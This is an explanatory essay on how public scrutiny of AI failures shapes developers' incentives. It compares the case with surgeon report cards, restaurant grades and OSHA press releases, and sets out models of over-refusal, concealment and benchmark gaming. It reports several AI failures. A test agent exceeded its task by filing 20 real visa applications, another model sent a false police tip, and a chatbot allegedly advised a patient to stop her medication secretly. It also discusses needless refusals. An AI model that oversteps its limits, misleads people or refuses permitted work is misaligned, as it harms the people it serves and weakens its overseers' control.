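# Public scrutiny of AI failures as an incentive, and the gaming it can produce

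## How AI failures become public, and what report cards are

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the United States government. The model's task was to fill in a practice copy of a form. When the practice copy failed to load, it found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. According to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), the department processed none of the applications, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. Soon afterwards a White House task force said AI developers must disclose such incidents immediately.

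Public scrutiny is attention from the press, users, customers, researchers or officials that makes a visible failure damaging to the developer. A developer that expects this damage has as much reason to make its failures less visible as to build a product that fails less. The pressure may therefore make products more reliable, or only make them look more reliable. AI developers have faced it for a fairly short time. Heart surgeons in New York have faced something like it since the early 1990s, when the state began to publish their patients' death rates. Research on these surgeons and on other professions with public scores is much older than any such research on AI.

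### How a failure comes to light

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or did something seriously unintended. Unintended behavior is a recent addition to the definition. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) still defines incidents by their effects in the world. In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary guidance that also covers "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside the developer is harmed. The visa applications appear to be a control incident. The agencies also ask for reports of near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not.

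AI failures become public most quickly through screenshots. The law firm Jones Walker warns that when a customer posts a chatbot's offensive answer, investors' doubts, regulators' inquiries and class-action lawsuits can follow. Users try a product in more ways than any test team would think of, so they are good at finding bizarre failures, but they tend to miss plausible errors because they believe them. They also see only their own conversations, so someone whose voice a scammer has cloned never sees the prompt. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, coded 499 publicly reported incidents and found that most of them harmed people who had not used the system at all.

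Journalists can check an account of an AI failure, ask the company about it, read the court file and connect it with other cases. But they need a case to start from, preferably one with a victim or a document. Small errors make a weak story, even when a product makes a million of them a day.

Outside researchers can measure a failure rate, which screenshots can't provide, by putting the same questions to several products and counting both the right and wrong answers. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites an independent audit of this kind, which made public the gaps in the error rates of commercial AI products. But researchers can test only what they can access. An outsider with an ordinary account would never have come across the visa applications, because they happened during the company's own tests.

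Incident databases collect failures that became public through the other routes. The AI Incident Database and a similar repository called AIAAIC rely on human editors, while a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, groups news reports automatically. Allmendinger and colleagues merged the three and counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026, of which 6,129 came from the OECD's monitor. Researchers can use such a collection to notice that a failure has happened before. However, the databases miss failures that the press doesn't cover, and Li and colleagues point out that harms that build up slowly, without a single triggering event, are unlikely to be recorded. The number of entries also doesn't measure how often failures happen. The AI Incident Database gained 148 entries between May and July 2026, including a cluster from Kosovo that Atherton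 (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, attributes partly to a deliberate search of Kosovo's local news.

Regulators can demand information that journalists can only request, but they often don't publish it. Reports required by the EU's AI Act, for instance, go to market surveillance authorities, not to the public. US securities law does require listed companies to publicly disclose material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the filings of the companies involved. In half of the cases, the company had not named that type of risk before the incident and did not name it in its next filing. The filings are a fair guide to risks to the company but a poor guide to risks to everyone else. Companies named the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as false output and security holes, but for only 2% of harms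 to society at large, such as disinformation.

A leaderboard ranks AI systems by their public scores on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks or comparisons. It is the closest thing in AI to a surgeon's published record, because every developer on it faces the same tasks and successes count as well as failures. The scores cover only what the benchmark tests, so a system that ranks first in mathematics may still invent a refund policy when answering a customer.

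Nobody sees more than the developer, which holds the logs of what its systems did, including in tests that outsiders know nothing about. Developers publish some of this, as Anthropic did in October. In securities filings it is rare: Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies themselves had reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents, under 2%. (That figure leaves out private companies. OpenAI alone accounts for more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet, Google's parent.)

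Developers also miss failures they don't look for. In July 2026 another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, and the police criticised the delay. A company that searched its logs less carefully might never have found the tip, and its record would look cleaner. This is surveillance bias, in which those who look harder for failures tend to record more of them. Candour also carries legal risk. Hoefer notes that a frank account of what failed, and of what engineers knew at the time, could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to the people trying to prevent the next incident. One remedy is a safe harbour, a legal promise not to use a good-faith report to punish whoever made it.

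### What a visible failure costs

*RealHarm* (2025), a collection of failures of language-model applications, ranks damage to reputation as the most common harm to deployers, the organisations that put an AI system into service. The consequences were severe in about a fifth of those cases, and the deployer often took the system offline. The severe cases include Microsoft's chatbot Tay and the delivery firm DPD's UK chatbot. The ranking partly reflects how cases are collected, since a failure that embarrassed nobody is unlikely to be included.

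Whether customers actually leave is harder to establish. According to The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025), 72% of S&P 500 companies called AI a material risk, up from 12% in 2023, and 38% named risk to their reputation in particular. These figures cover the risks companies report, whether out of real concern or legal caution, and don't measure how many customers they lost.

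Lawsuits are easier to observe. In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026), they allege that before her death GPT-4o drew up a 25-day schedule for coming off her epilepsy medication and advised her not to tell her doctors. The developer does not always pay, though. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes courts, regulators and insurers making businesses pay for answers that their chatbots made up, and *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) records a $31,000 fine for a California law firm that submitted a brief with fabricated citations. The model's developer would be affected only if customers like the law firm complained or went elsewhere.

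Governments can also take away permission to operate. In one case from Atherton's roundup, the Chinese city of Zhuzhou suspended Hellobike's robotaxi service after a vehicle struck two pedestrians. The American robotaxi firm Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023. The effect on staff is less well documented. *When AI Fails, What Works?* offers only an anecdote about a company that lost the trust of its employees as well as its readers.

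Researchers have tried to measure the effect on share prices, using event studies. The method starts from how a company's shares usually move with the market and estimates what they would have returned on a given day had nothing happened. The difference is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here a and b are estimated from the share's returns before the event. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over the days around the event, and is the usual measure of what the event cost shareholders.

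*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average short-term cumulative loss of 21.04% at five US firms, and a three-day loss of 0.13% across the financial industry. The first number is probably a bad guide to the loss from a typical failure, because one extreme case can greatly raise an average of five firms. The firms with AI incidents also had higher bankruptcy risk and weaker cash flow than firms without them, so some may have been financially weak before the incidents.

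*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that firm value fell. Small firms lost more than large ones, and recent failures cost more than earlier ones. Failures of accuracy did the most damage, followed by safety, then privacy, then fairness. If this ordering holds, a developer that listens to its shareholders will give accuracy much higher priority than fairness.

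Even these results call for caution because they depend on statistical corrections. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* found no statistically significant market-wide effect for incidents between 2012 and 2022 after adjusting for the extra volatility around an event and for the tendency of shares to move together. Single cases are even weaker evidence. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after its Bard chatbot gave false information in a promotional video, but critics were already doubting the company's readiness in AI, so it is hard to say how much of the fall the video caused. Companies may also be able to limit such falls in advance, since Jiang and colleagues, cited by Allmendinger and colleagues, found that share prices react less to an incident when the company had already disclosed the risk.

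### New York's report card for bypass surgery

A report card is a published score of how well a named provider, such as a surgeon, school or AI developer, performs. In health care, *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2002) uses the term for public disclosure of patient outcomes for individual doctors or hospitals.

In December 1990 New York's Department of Health published each hospital's death rate for coronary artery bypass surgery, which routes blood around a blocked heart artery. In 1992 it published rates for individual surgeons, after the newspaper *Newsday* sued for the figures. Bypass surgery suited this kind of reporting because hospitals performed it often enough to compare their death rates, and a death in hospital is hard to misrecord.

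Raw death rates would have been unfair to a surgeon who took on the sickest patients. So for every patient the hospital filled in a form recording age, heart function, earlier heart operations and other illnesses. From the forms of the whole state the department estimated each patient's chance of dying, and the average of those chances over a surgeon's patients gave an expected death rate. The published score was:

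risk-adjusted rate = (observed rate ÷ expected rate) × statewide rate

Risk adjustment corrects a provider's score for the difficulty of the cases the provider took on. Suppose that 3% of patients die across the state. One surgeon loses 4% of her patients, but they were so ill that 5% were expected to die, so her score is 4 ÷ 5 × 3%, or 2.4%. Another loses only 2% of his patients, but they were healthy and only 1% were expected to die, so his score is 6%, which is much worse. Risk adjustment can correct only for what is on the form, which the hospital's own staff fill in.

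The other difficulty was chance. A surgeon with a hundred patients a year may have two or three deaths, so one more or one fewer changes the rate a lot. The department therefore pooled several years of each surgeon's operations and marked the hospitals and surgeons whose rates differed from the statewide rate by more than chance would easily explain.

News about AI failures seldom includes either safeguard. Readers learn that a chatbot gave a terrible answer, but not how many answers it gave that day or how hard the questions were.

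### Five responses to a public score

Dranove and colleagues note that a report card may give patients information they need, but may also give doctors a reason to turn away the sickest patients. More generally, a surgeon, school or AI developer whose failures are public can respond in five ways.

- Improve. The surgeon finds out why patients die and changes the procedure, or the developer finds out why the system errs and fixes it.
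- Refuse. The AI system declines requests that might end badly. When it declines a harmless request that it could have served, that is over-refusal. A common cause is a false positive, a harmless request that a safety filter flags as harmful. Discord, the messaging platform, reportedly banned more than 8,000 users in July 2026 after its automated moderation misjudged innocent images, which is the same error in another setting.
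- Avoid hard cases. This is selection, raising a score by choosing easier patients, pupils, users, topics or tasks. It happens earlier than refusal: the developer keeps a product out of hospitals, say, so the hard question never arrives.
- Conceal. The provider hides a failure, files it under a milder name or takes care not to look for it.
- Aim at the test. The developer tunes its system to the benchmark, and the score rises whether or not the product gets better at anything else.

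Gaming means improving a published score without improving the quality that the score should measure. Concealment is always gaming. Refusal and selection are harder to classify because they are sometimes the right decision. An operation may be more dangerous than the disease, and a chatbot is right to refuse to plan a patient's withdrawal from seizure medication. A surgeon can have fewer deaths by turning away either hopeless cases or merely risky ones, and nobody can tell from the death rate alone which kind the surgeon refused.

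## A simple model of how blame for errors changes a developer's choices

An AI system is right to refuse a request when a wrong answer might do more harm than a correct one would do good. A small model, meant only as an illustration, makes this more exact. Its numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic easy.

Suppose the system would answer a request badly with probability p. A good answer brings a benefit b, a bad answer does harm h, and a refusal does neither. Society is better off with an answer when

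(1 − p)b > ph

which is the same as p < b/(b + h). If b is 1 and h is 4, the cut-off is 1/5, or 0.20, so the system should answer whenever the chance of an error is below 20%.

The developer does a different sum. It captures only a share a of the benefit, for instance through subscriptions, and the harm falls on someone else. But with probability v an error becomes public, and then it costs the developer R in lost customers, lawsuits and so on. The developer therefore answers when (1 − p)ab > pvR, and its cut-off is

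ab/(ab + vR)

With a at 0.5 and R at 100, the result depends heavily on v:

| Chance that an error becomes public (v) | Developer's cut-off | Compared with society's 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.33 | Too lax |
| 0.02 | 0.20 | Right |
| 0.10 | 0.048 | Too strict |

In the last row, the developer refuses any request it is less than about 95% sure of answering correctly. If a request has a 10% chance of error, an answer is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 to society. The developer still refuses, because the expected penalty for an error, vR, is 10, which makes the answer worth 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.55 to the developer.

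The penalty that gives the right cut-off is smaller than the harm from an error. The two cut-offs match when vR = ah, which is 2 here, while the harm is 4. A developer that was penalized for the full harm but received only half the benefit would have a cut-off of 0.11 and would refuse too often.

The model assumes that the developer knows p for each request, which real developers know only roughly. It also assumes that every error has the same chance v of becoming public, although users notice an offensive joke more readily than a wrong drug dose. If v is 0.10 for the joke and 0.01 for the dose, the same product will be too strict about jokes and too lax about medicine, even though the wrong dose does far more harm.

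### Putting a price on refusals

In the calculations above, a refusal costs the developer only the lost income. *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich, 2025) models a human adviser in a similar position, who decides whether to recommend a risky project. If she recommends it and it fails, everyone sees the failure, but if she never proposes a good project, no one sees what was missed. If success brings a gain G and failure brings a loss L, she should recommend the project when she is at least L/(G + L) confident that it will succeed. This is the same as society's cut-off, but expressed as a chance of success instead of a chance of error. For a gain of 1 and a loss of 4, she should be at least 80% confident.

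She will require more confidence than that before recommending a risky project, even if she wants exactly what her employer wants. The market can't see how confident she was, so it judges her as it would the average person who recommends a risky project. If she is only just confident enough, she is more likely to fail than that average person, so she expects the recommendation to hurt her reputation, while playing safe would leave it unchanged.

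Now suppose that someone counts an AI system's refusals, and that each one costs the developer r. The cut-off becomes

(ab + r)/(ab + vR)

In the strict case, where v is 0.10, setting r at 1.6 gives 2.1/10.5, or 0.20 again. The charge can be small compared with R because the developer incurs it on every refusal, but incurs R only when an answer is wrong and somebody notices. Too high a charge is also harmful, since at an r of 10 the developer would answer everything.

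*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) derives nearly the same rule for scoring language models. A correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses L points and a needless refusal loses C points. The model should answer when its chance of being right is at least (L − C)/(1 + L). If an error loses 4 points, this threshold is 80% when refusals carry no penalty and 40% when a needless refusal loses 2 points, the benchmark's main setting.

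The researchers tested 20 models on 15,000 questions. Half of these called for a refusal, a correction or a request for clarification, for instance because they rested on a false premise. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75% of the answerable questions but held back on only 62% of the others. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash correctly answered 62% of the answerable questions but held back on 92% of the others, and got the better overall score. A model can therefore make fewer errors on answerable questions and still be worse at deciding when to answer. Letting a model reason at length sometimes had this effect. Switching on reasoning raised MiMo V2.5's score from 60% to 74% on answerable questions but lowered it from 82% to 58% on the others. The benchmark can't show how strict a safety filter should be, because a question with missing information is a different problem from a dangerous one.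 The penalties for errors also come mainly from the judgments of other language models, which the researchers checked against people's judgments on a sample.

One could reduce the penalty for failures instead of penalizing refusals. Lukyanov and colleagues find that the cheapest way to make an adviser bolder is to protect her after a failure, for example by promising that she will keep her job. A bonus for success costs more because most of it goes to confident advisers who would have recommended the project anyway. In their numerical example, protection costs 39% less. They also find that the employer should never remove all of the excess caution, since removing the last of it costs more than it is worth.

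Applying this to AI developers would be risky because the model leaves out hidden effort. The adviser can't make the project itself more likely to succeed, whereas a developer can do a great deal to prevent failure. Protection after failure would give the developer less reason to make that effort.

### What the developer buys

So far p and v have been fixed, but a developer can spend money to change either. For example, the developer answers requests with a 4% chance of error even when v is 0.10, and each such request is then worth 0.08 to the developer on average. If the developer makes the product more reliable and halves p, it gains 0.21 per request. If it conceals more of its errors and halves v, it gains 0.20. So the developer would pay almost the same for either change, although society gains 0.10 per request from the first and nothing from the second.

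The developer can also spend money to raise its leaderboard score. If customers choose by leaderboard, and a few more points would bring in an extra 0.20 per request, those points are worth 0.20 per request whether they come from a better product or from practice on the test.

A developer interested only in profit will start with whichever of these is cheapest. The first purchase also changes the value of the next. Once the developer has halved v, halving p brings in only 0.11 instead of 0.21, because there is less bad publicity left to avoid. Concealment also has a benefit, since it raises the cut-off from 0.048 to 0.091 and so leads the developer to answer more of the requests that society wants answered. This is a poor argument for secrecy, because a charge on refusals would also raise the cut-off without halving the reward for reliability.

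*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), an analysis of insurance for AI agents, gives an example of this choice. Insurers and their customers who want to limit what they might have to pay sometimes prefer to hire lawyers rather than safety engineers. Companies then suppress the findings of their own investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This example comes from insurance against cyberattacks, but the analysis finds no reason why AI should be different.

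In this model, a penalty on errors alone can't make the developer both answer the right requests and invest enough in reliability; that also takes a penalty on refusals. Eliminating the chance of error on an answered request would give society a gain of (b + h)p, or 5p, and the developer a gain of (ab + vR)p. When vR is 2, which gives the right cut-off, the developer gains only 2.5p, so it has half the incentive it should have to improve the product. Raising vR to 4.5 corrects this but lowers the cut-off to 0.10. A charge of 0.5 on each refusal then brings the cut-off back to 0.20.

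A developer's choices also depend on who pays for errors. Many developers sell their models to other companies, which offer them to the public. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one such developer and several competing customers, such as travel agencies with chatbots. The agencies bear the cost of accidents, and the developer benefits from safety only through the fees it can negotiate. Competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The developer may invest too little, because its fees don't cover the full value of its safety work to others.

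The basic version assumes that the developer's own reputation doesn't suffer, which poorly fits OpenAI after the lawsuit over Bowen Wan's death. Tsoy reports similar results when the developer is liable too. A bigger limitation is that in this model extra safety training never makes the product less useful, so over-refusal can't arise.

R is also unlikely to stay at 100. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025) shows that experts become more cautious as their reputation rises, if failures then hurt them more and successes don't help enough to make up for it. Reputation may also affect investment. Wolitzky's MIT lecture notes, *Reputation in Markets* (2024), explain Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's model of a market where customers learn about quality only from breakdowns. Firms in that model keep investing while their reputation is good and stop when it is bad,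 because they then have little left to lose. A developer with a good name might therefore build a more reliable product and also refuse more requests. But the best-known developers may not have the most to lose, since small firms lost more than large ones in Song and colleagues' study.

### Effort moves to the tasks that outsiders measure

A developer works on many things at once, and outsiders measure only some of them. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study this problem with the example of teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test scores. The tests cover basic skills. They don't cover curiosity or creative thinking, so a teacher who wants the bonus may spend less time on those. (A teacher may also raise the score alone. The paper mentions one in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 after giving her geography classes answers to the state test.)

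In the model, a worker decides once how much effort to put into each task. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a rate for measured results. Suppose there are two tasks, that the employer can measure only the first, and that the worker doesn't mind risk. The best rate is then

rate = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task becomes harder as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ is how much harder it becomes when the worker does more of the measured task. If B₁ and B₂ are both 1, the best rate is 0.5 when the tasks compete for the worker's time and C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂ is 0.5, and 1.5 when work on one task makes the other easier and the ratio is −0.5.

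Sometimes the best incentive rate is zero. A building contractor can divide his attention between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and working carefully, which she can't. If he can shift his attention freely, any bonus for finishing on time will make him neglect care completely. If the job is worthless without care, the homeowner should therefore offer a fixed price. This result depends on Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption that he will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

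They also cite studies of electronics firms that are consistent with the theory. The firms tended to employ their own sales staff when it was hard to measure what each person sold. Such staff usually have weaker commissions than independent agents.

For an AI developer, the measured tasks are doing well on benchmarks and avoiding the kinds of failure that people post online. The unmeasured tasks include avoiding errors that look plausible and harms that build up slowly. Whether pressure on the measured tasks damages the unmeasured ones depends on C₁₂. Better training data may reduce both kinds of error, so that public pressure does more good than it seems to. But a filter for one embarrassing phrase takes up engineers' time without fixing anything else.

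The theory fits less well in other respects. A homeowner can choose to offer a fixed price, but nobody sets the rate at which the public punishes AI failures, so nobody can reduce it to zero. Bad publicity is also very uneven, since most errors do the developer no harm and a few do a great deal, whereas the worker's pay rises steadily with measured results. One of the paper's remedies, giving the measured and unmeasured tasks to different people, might still work inside a company. For example, the company could pay a team that looks for plausible errors a salary that doesn't depend on benchmark scores.

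### The honest expert who avoids the right answer

Besides neglect, another danger is that an honest expert may knowingly do the wrong thing because the right thing looks bad. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) constructs a case in which this destroys all the value of the expert's work.

The expert is a car mechanic. Half the cars need a tune-up and half need a new engine, and only he can tell which. A customer gains u from the right repair, loses a larger amount, w, from the wrong one, and gets nothing if she stays away. There is a small chance that the mechanic is a crook who replaces every engine. Otherwise he is honest and shares his customers' gains and losses. Customers can see which repairs he did in the past, but not whether the cars needed them.

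Suppose that replacing 100 engines in a row would convince everyone that a mechanic is a crook. After 99, an honest mechanic gets a car that needs a new engine. If he replaces the engine, he loses all future business. He does a useless tune-up instead, which proves he is honest because a crook never does tune-ups. Customers can predict this, so they stay away from any mechanic who has replaced 99 engines in a row. An honest mechanic then has to prove himself after 98, and the same reasoning applies to 97, 96 and so on, until nobody hires him.

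This happens only if the mechanic cares enough about the future. In Wolitzky's account, each later customer must count for at least (u + w)/(2u + w) as much as the one before, assuming that a mechanic who has proved his honesty always gets hired. With u at 1 and w at 2, the minimum is 75%. A less patient mechanic would fit the engine.

In AI, the equivalent of a new engine is a correct answer that looks reckless. A nurse may have a good reason to ask how much of a drug is lethal, but a screenshot of the answer looks much the same as a screenshot from a system that would tell anybody. The developer can show that it is careful by having its system refuse her.

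This story doesn't apply to everything a chatbot does. *When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2002) identifies two main conditions for it. Customers must be free to stay away, and everything the expert could do to attract them must carry some risk of looking bad. AI users can usually leave, so the first condition is usually met. The second is unlikely to hold for translation, because few people would take a good translation as a sign of recklessness, but it is more plausible for questions about drugs, weapons or computer security. Even there, the effect disappears if customers think it likely enough that the expert will always do the right thing, regardless of the effect on his reputation. With the same values of u and w, a probability above one third is enough.

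The mechanic's customers also never find out whether he was right, while a programmer can run the code that a chatbot wrote. The customers see his whole record, while the public remembers a few notorious AI failures. Sperisen (2018), in *BAD REPUTATION UNDER BOUNDED AND FADING MEMORY*, finds that the market still unravels even when customers see only the recent past, provided they can see far enough back. If they see very little, the market survives, but only because they learn too little for reputation to affect their decisions.

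Each motorist in the model also cares only about her own visit. Ely and Välimäki show that the losses are avoidable when everyone cares about the long run. A hospital that expects to use an AI system for years has a reason to put up with an alarming answer and find out whether it was correct, but someone who sees the same answer in a screenshot has no such reason.

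## When public scrutiny makes products more reliable

Public scrutiny sometimes leads providers to fix faults instead of hiding them. The most convincing evidence comes from studies of surgeons, restaurants and workplaces, because researchers could compare those that faced publicity with similar ones that didn't. The evidence about AI developers is thinner, and the developers produced much of it themselves.

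### Deaths after bypass surgery

New York's report card for bypass surgery is the best-known success. In *The Decline in Coronary Artery Bypass Graft Surgery Mortality*, Hannan, Kumar and colleagues studied all 57,187 patients who had the operation on its own in the state's 30 bypass hospitals from 1989 to 1992. The risk-adjusted death rate fell 41% over those years, from 4.17% to 2.45%.

Part of that fall in the risk-adjusted death rate may reflect changes in record-keeping. The unadjusted rate fell by about half as much, from 3.52% to 2.78%, or 21%. The rest of the improvement comes from the hospitals reporting sicker patients on their own forms over the years. If staff had just become more thorough about recording illnesses, the risk-adjusted rate would have fallen without any surgeon getting better.

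Peterson, DeLong and colleagues (1998), in *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling*, avoided the problem by using records from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans. Between 1987 and 1992, unadjusted deaths within 30 days of surgery fell by 33% among New York's Medicare patients and by 19% nationwide. New York's death rate therefore ended up about 17% lower than if it had followed the national trend, which is a large gain but well short of 41%.

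Even the smaller figure may overstate the report card's effect. *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery* reports a fall in deaths comparable to New York's in Massachusetts, which didn't publish such results. Patient selection is another possible explanation, and Dranove and colleagues think it mattered a great deal. However, Hannan found some evidence in favour of report cards in *Provider profiling and quality improvement efforts in coronary artery bypass graft surgery*, which compared regions between 1994 and 1999. Only New Jersey, the one region that started its programme in that period, had a significant fall in risk-adjusted deaths. That would fit a report card producing most of its benefit soon after it is introduced.

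Patients don't seem to have caused the improvement. Ashish Jha, who studied New York's ratings from 1989 to 2002, said there was "no real evidence" that patients used them to choose a better hospital, according to the Commonwealth Fund's *Patients may be making fatal mistake ignoring bypass ratings*. He also found that surgeons with poor results were more likely to change profession. The physician Mark Chassin credited pressure from other doctors and the health department's work with particular hospitals, according to *'Managed competition'* (1997).

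Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic*, tried to separate professional pride from money as motives among heart surgeons in Pennsylvania, which had its own report cards. For each surgeon, he estimated how much the report card would change demand from patients and how much the surgeon would learn from it about his performance compared with that of his peers. Surgeons responded four times as strongly to what they learned as to the change in demand, whereas a surgeon who cared only about income would have responded only to demand.

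The surgeons may not have improved purely out of conscience. A surgeon with a bad score may also fear his colleagues' contempt or a talk with the head of his department, and neither affects how many patients want him. It is also unclear how far the result applies to companies. An engineer may be ashamed of a bad audit but usually doesn't decide the release date.

### Restaurant grades

Restaurant customers in Los Angeles County responded when hygiene grades became public. The county had inspected kitchens for years without requiring restaurants to show the results. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary kitchens, and two months later the county began issuing grade cards. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. Some cities in the county immediately required restaurants to display the card in the window.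 Others adopted the rule months later, and until then restaurants there could choose whether to display it.

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, followed more than 13,000 of these restaurants. The average inspection score rose from about 75 to about 90 in three years, but most of that had nothing to do with the cards. In July 1997 the county had stopped including the inspector's overall impression in the score, which added about 8 points. Another revision in March 1998 added about 2. Jin and Leslie estimate that the cards themselves added 4.4 points where display was compulsory and 3.25 where it was voluntary. (Restaurants in the voluntary cities may have been preparing for the compulsory rule.)

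They also had tax records of each restaurant's revenue. Before the cards, a change in a restaurant's hygiene score had no detectable effect on its revenue. Once restaurants had to display the cards, those with an A earned 5.7% more than before, nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant. Those with a B gained 0.7% and those with a C lost about 1%, so a restaurant with a B had a good reason to clean up.

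Restaurants also had a good reason to charm inspectors, who may have become more generous once a low score could hurt a business. Jin and Leslie therefore looked at hospital admissions for food-related illness, which neither restaurants nor inspectors controlled. They found that these admissions fell by 20% in Los Angeles compared with the rest of California.

This result became one of the most influential in research on disclosure, but it has not held up well. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital data from five years to 26. Southern California had a huge salmonella outbreak in the mid-1990s, and admissions in Los Angeles peaked in 1994 and were already falling when grading began. Ho and colleagues then applied the original method to neighbouring counties that had not changed their restaurant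 grading and found almost the same apparent effect.

In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by the fall in illness relative to the whole of California, but agreed that it is insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggest that grading in Los Angeles may have led restaurants in nearby counties to clean up too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, question whether grading could have immediately cut illness by 20% across the whole region. The outbreak seems the more likely explanation. Nobody in this exchange overturned the findings on scores and revenue, so the cards probably changed how restaurants behaved, but it is unknown whether fewer people fell ill.

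Other places have had less success even with the scores. In *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho (2012) examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions. In San Diego, nearly every restaurant got an A, so customers could learn almost nothing from the grade. In New York City, which introduced letter grades in 2010, a restaurant's score in one year poorly predicted its later cleanliness. Ho suspects that New York's complicated criteria made it hard for inspectors to score consistently. He found no discernible health benefit, and inspectors were spending time resolving grades at fairly safe restaurants that they could have spent at dangerous ones.

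*Restaurant inspection letter grades and salmonella infections, New York, New York, USA* (2018) reports a more favourable result from a later comparison. Salmonella infections in New York City fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state between 2011 and 2015, compared with the five years before. However, the comparison covers only one city and one disease, and the Los Angeles case shows how easily a local outbreak can distort such a result.

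### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

Most publicity about AI failures singles out one company, unlike a report card, which covers everyone. The closest parallel is a policy of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces. In May 2009 OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever the penalties from an inspection reached $40,000 in most regions or $45,000 in the others. It did not announce the rule publicly.

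The cut-off created something close to an experiment, which economists call a regression discontinuity design. A site with a $39,000 penalty is probably about as dangerous as one with a $41,000 penalty, but the second is much more likely to appear in the local newspaper. If nearby employers behave differently after a penalty just above the cut-off than after one just below it, the publicity is probably the reason.

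In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) studied how OSHA press releases about one employer affected others that had not been in the news. After a press release, OSHA found 73% fewer violations at other sites in the same industry within five kilometres, and the effect was detectable up to 50 kilometres away. Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to prevent as many violations as one press release. His estimate in a 2017 version of the paper was at least 40, so the exact number is less certain than the finding that a press release prevents more violations than an inspection.

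The main difficulty is that OSHA records violations only at the sites it inspects. Johnson explains in his online appendix that this could bias the result if a press release also changes which sites are inspected. For example, if inspectors then visited more of the safer sites, violations would seem to fall even if no employer had improved. Injuries provide a partial check, because a death or very serious accident can trigger an inspection. Johnson found that these inspections also became rarer after a press release.

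The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), a summary of the research, reports that safety improved only where unions were strong. Fear of OSHA, rather than of bad publicity, doesn't easily explain this difference, since employers with weak unions nearby could read about the same large fines in press releases and did nothing. Johnson argues that workers used the news to demand safer conditions, and that employers gave in, or acted first, where workers had the power to make trouble. He also found larger effects in areas with robust local newspapers.

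### The re-audit of face-analysis software

The closest parallel in AI to Johnson's study comes from 2018 and 2019. In February 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of commercial software that classified a person's gender from a photograph. They tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii on 1,270 photographs of African and European members of parliament. All three made few errors on lighter-skinned men and many on darker-skinned women.

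Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added two companies that the first audit had not named, Amazon and Kairos. These were the error rates for darker-skinned women:

| Company | First audit | Re-audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
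| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had released better products by the time of the re-audit. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, were doing about as badly as the other three had done before it, although they could have read the audit and run the same kind of test themselves. This seems to differ from Johnson's result, in which publicity about one employer led its neighbours to improve. A possible reason is that OSHA might visit the neighbours next, while Amazon and Kairos had no particular reason to expect an audit.

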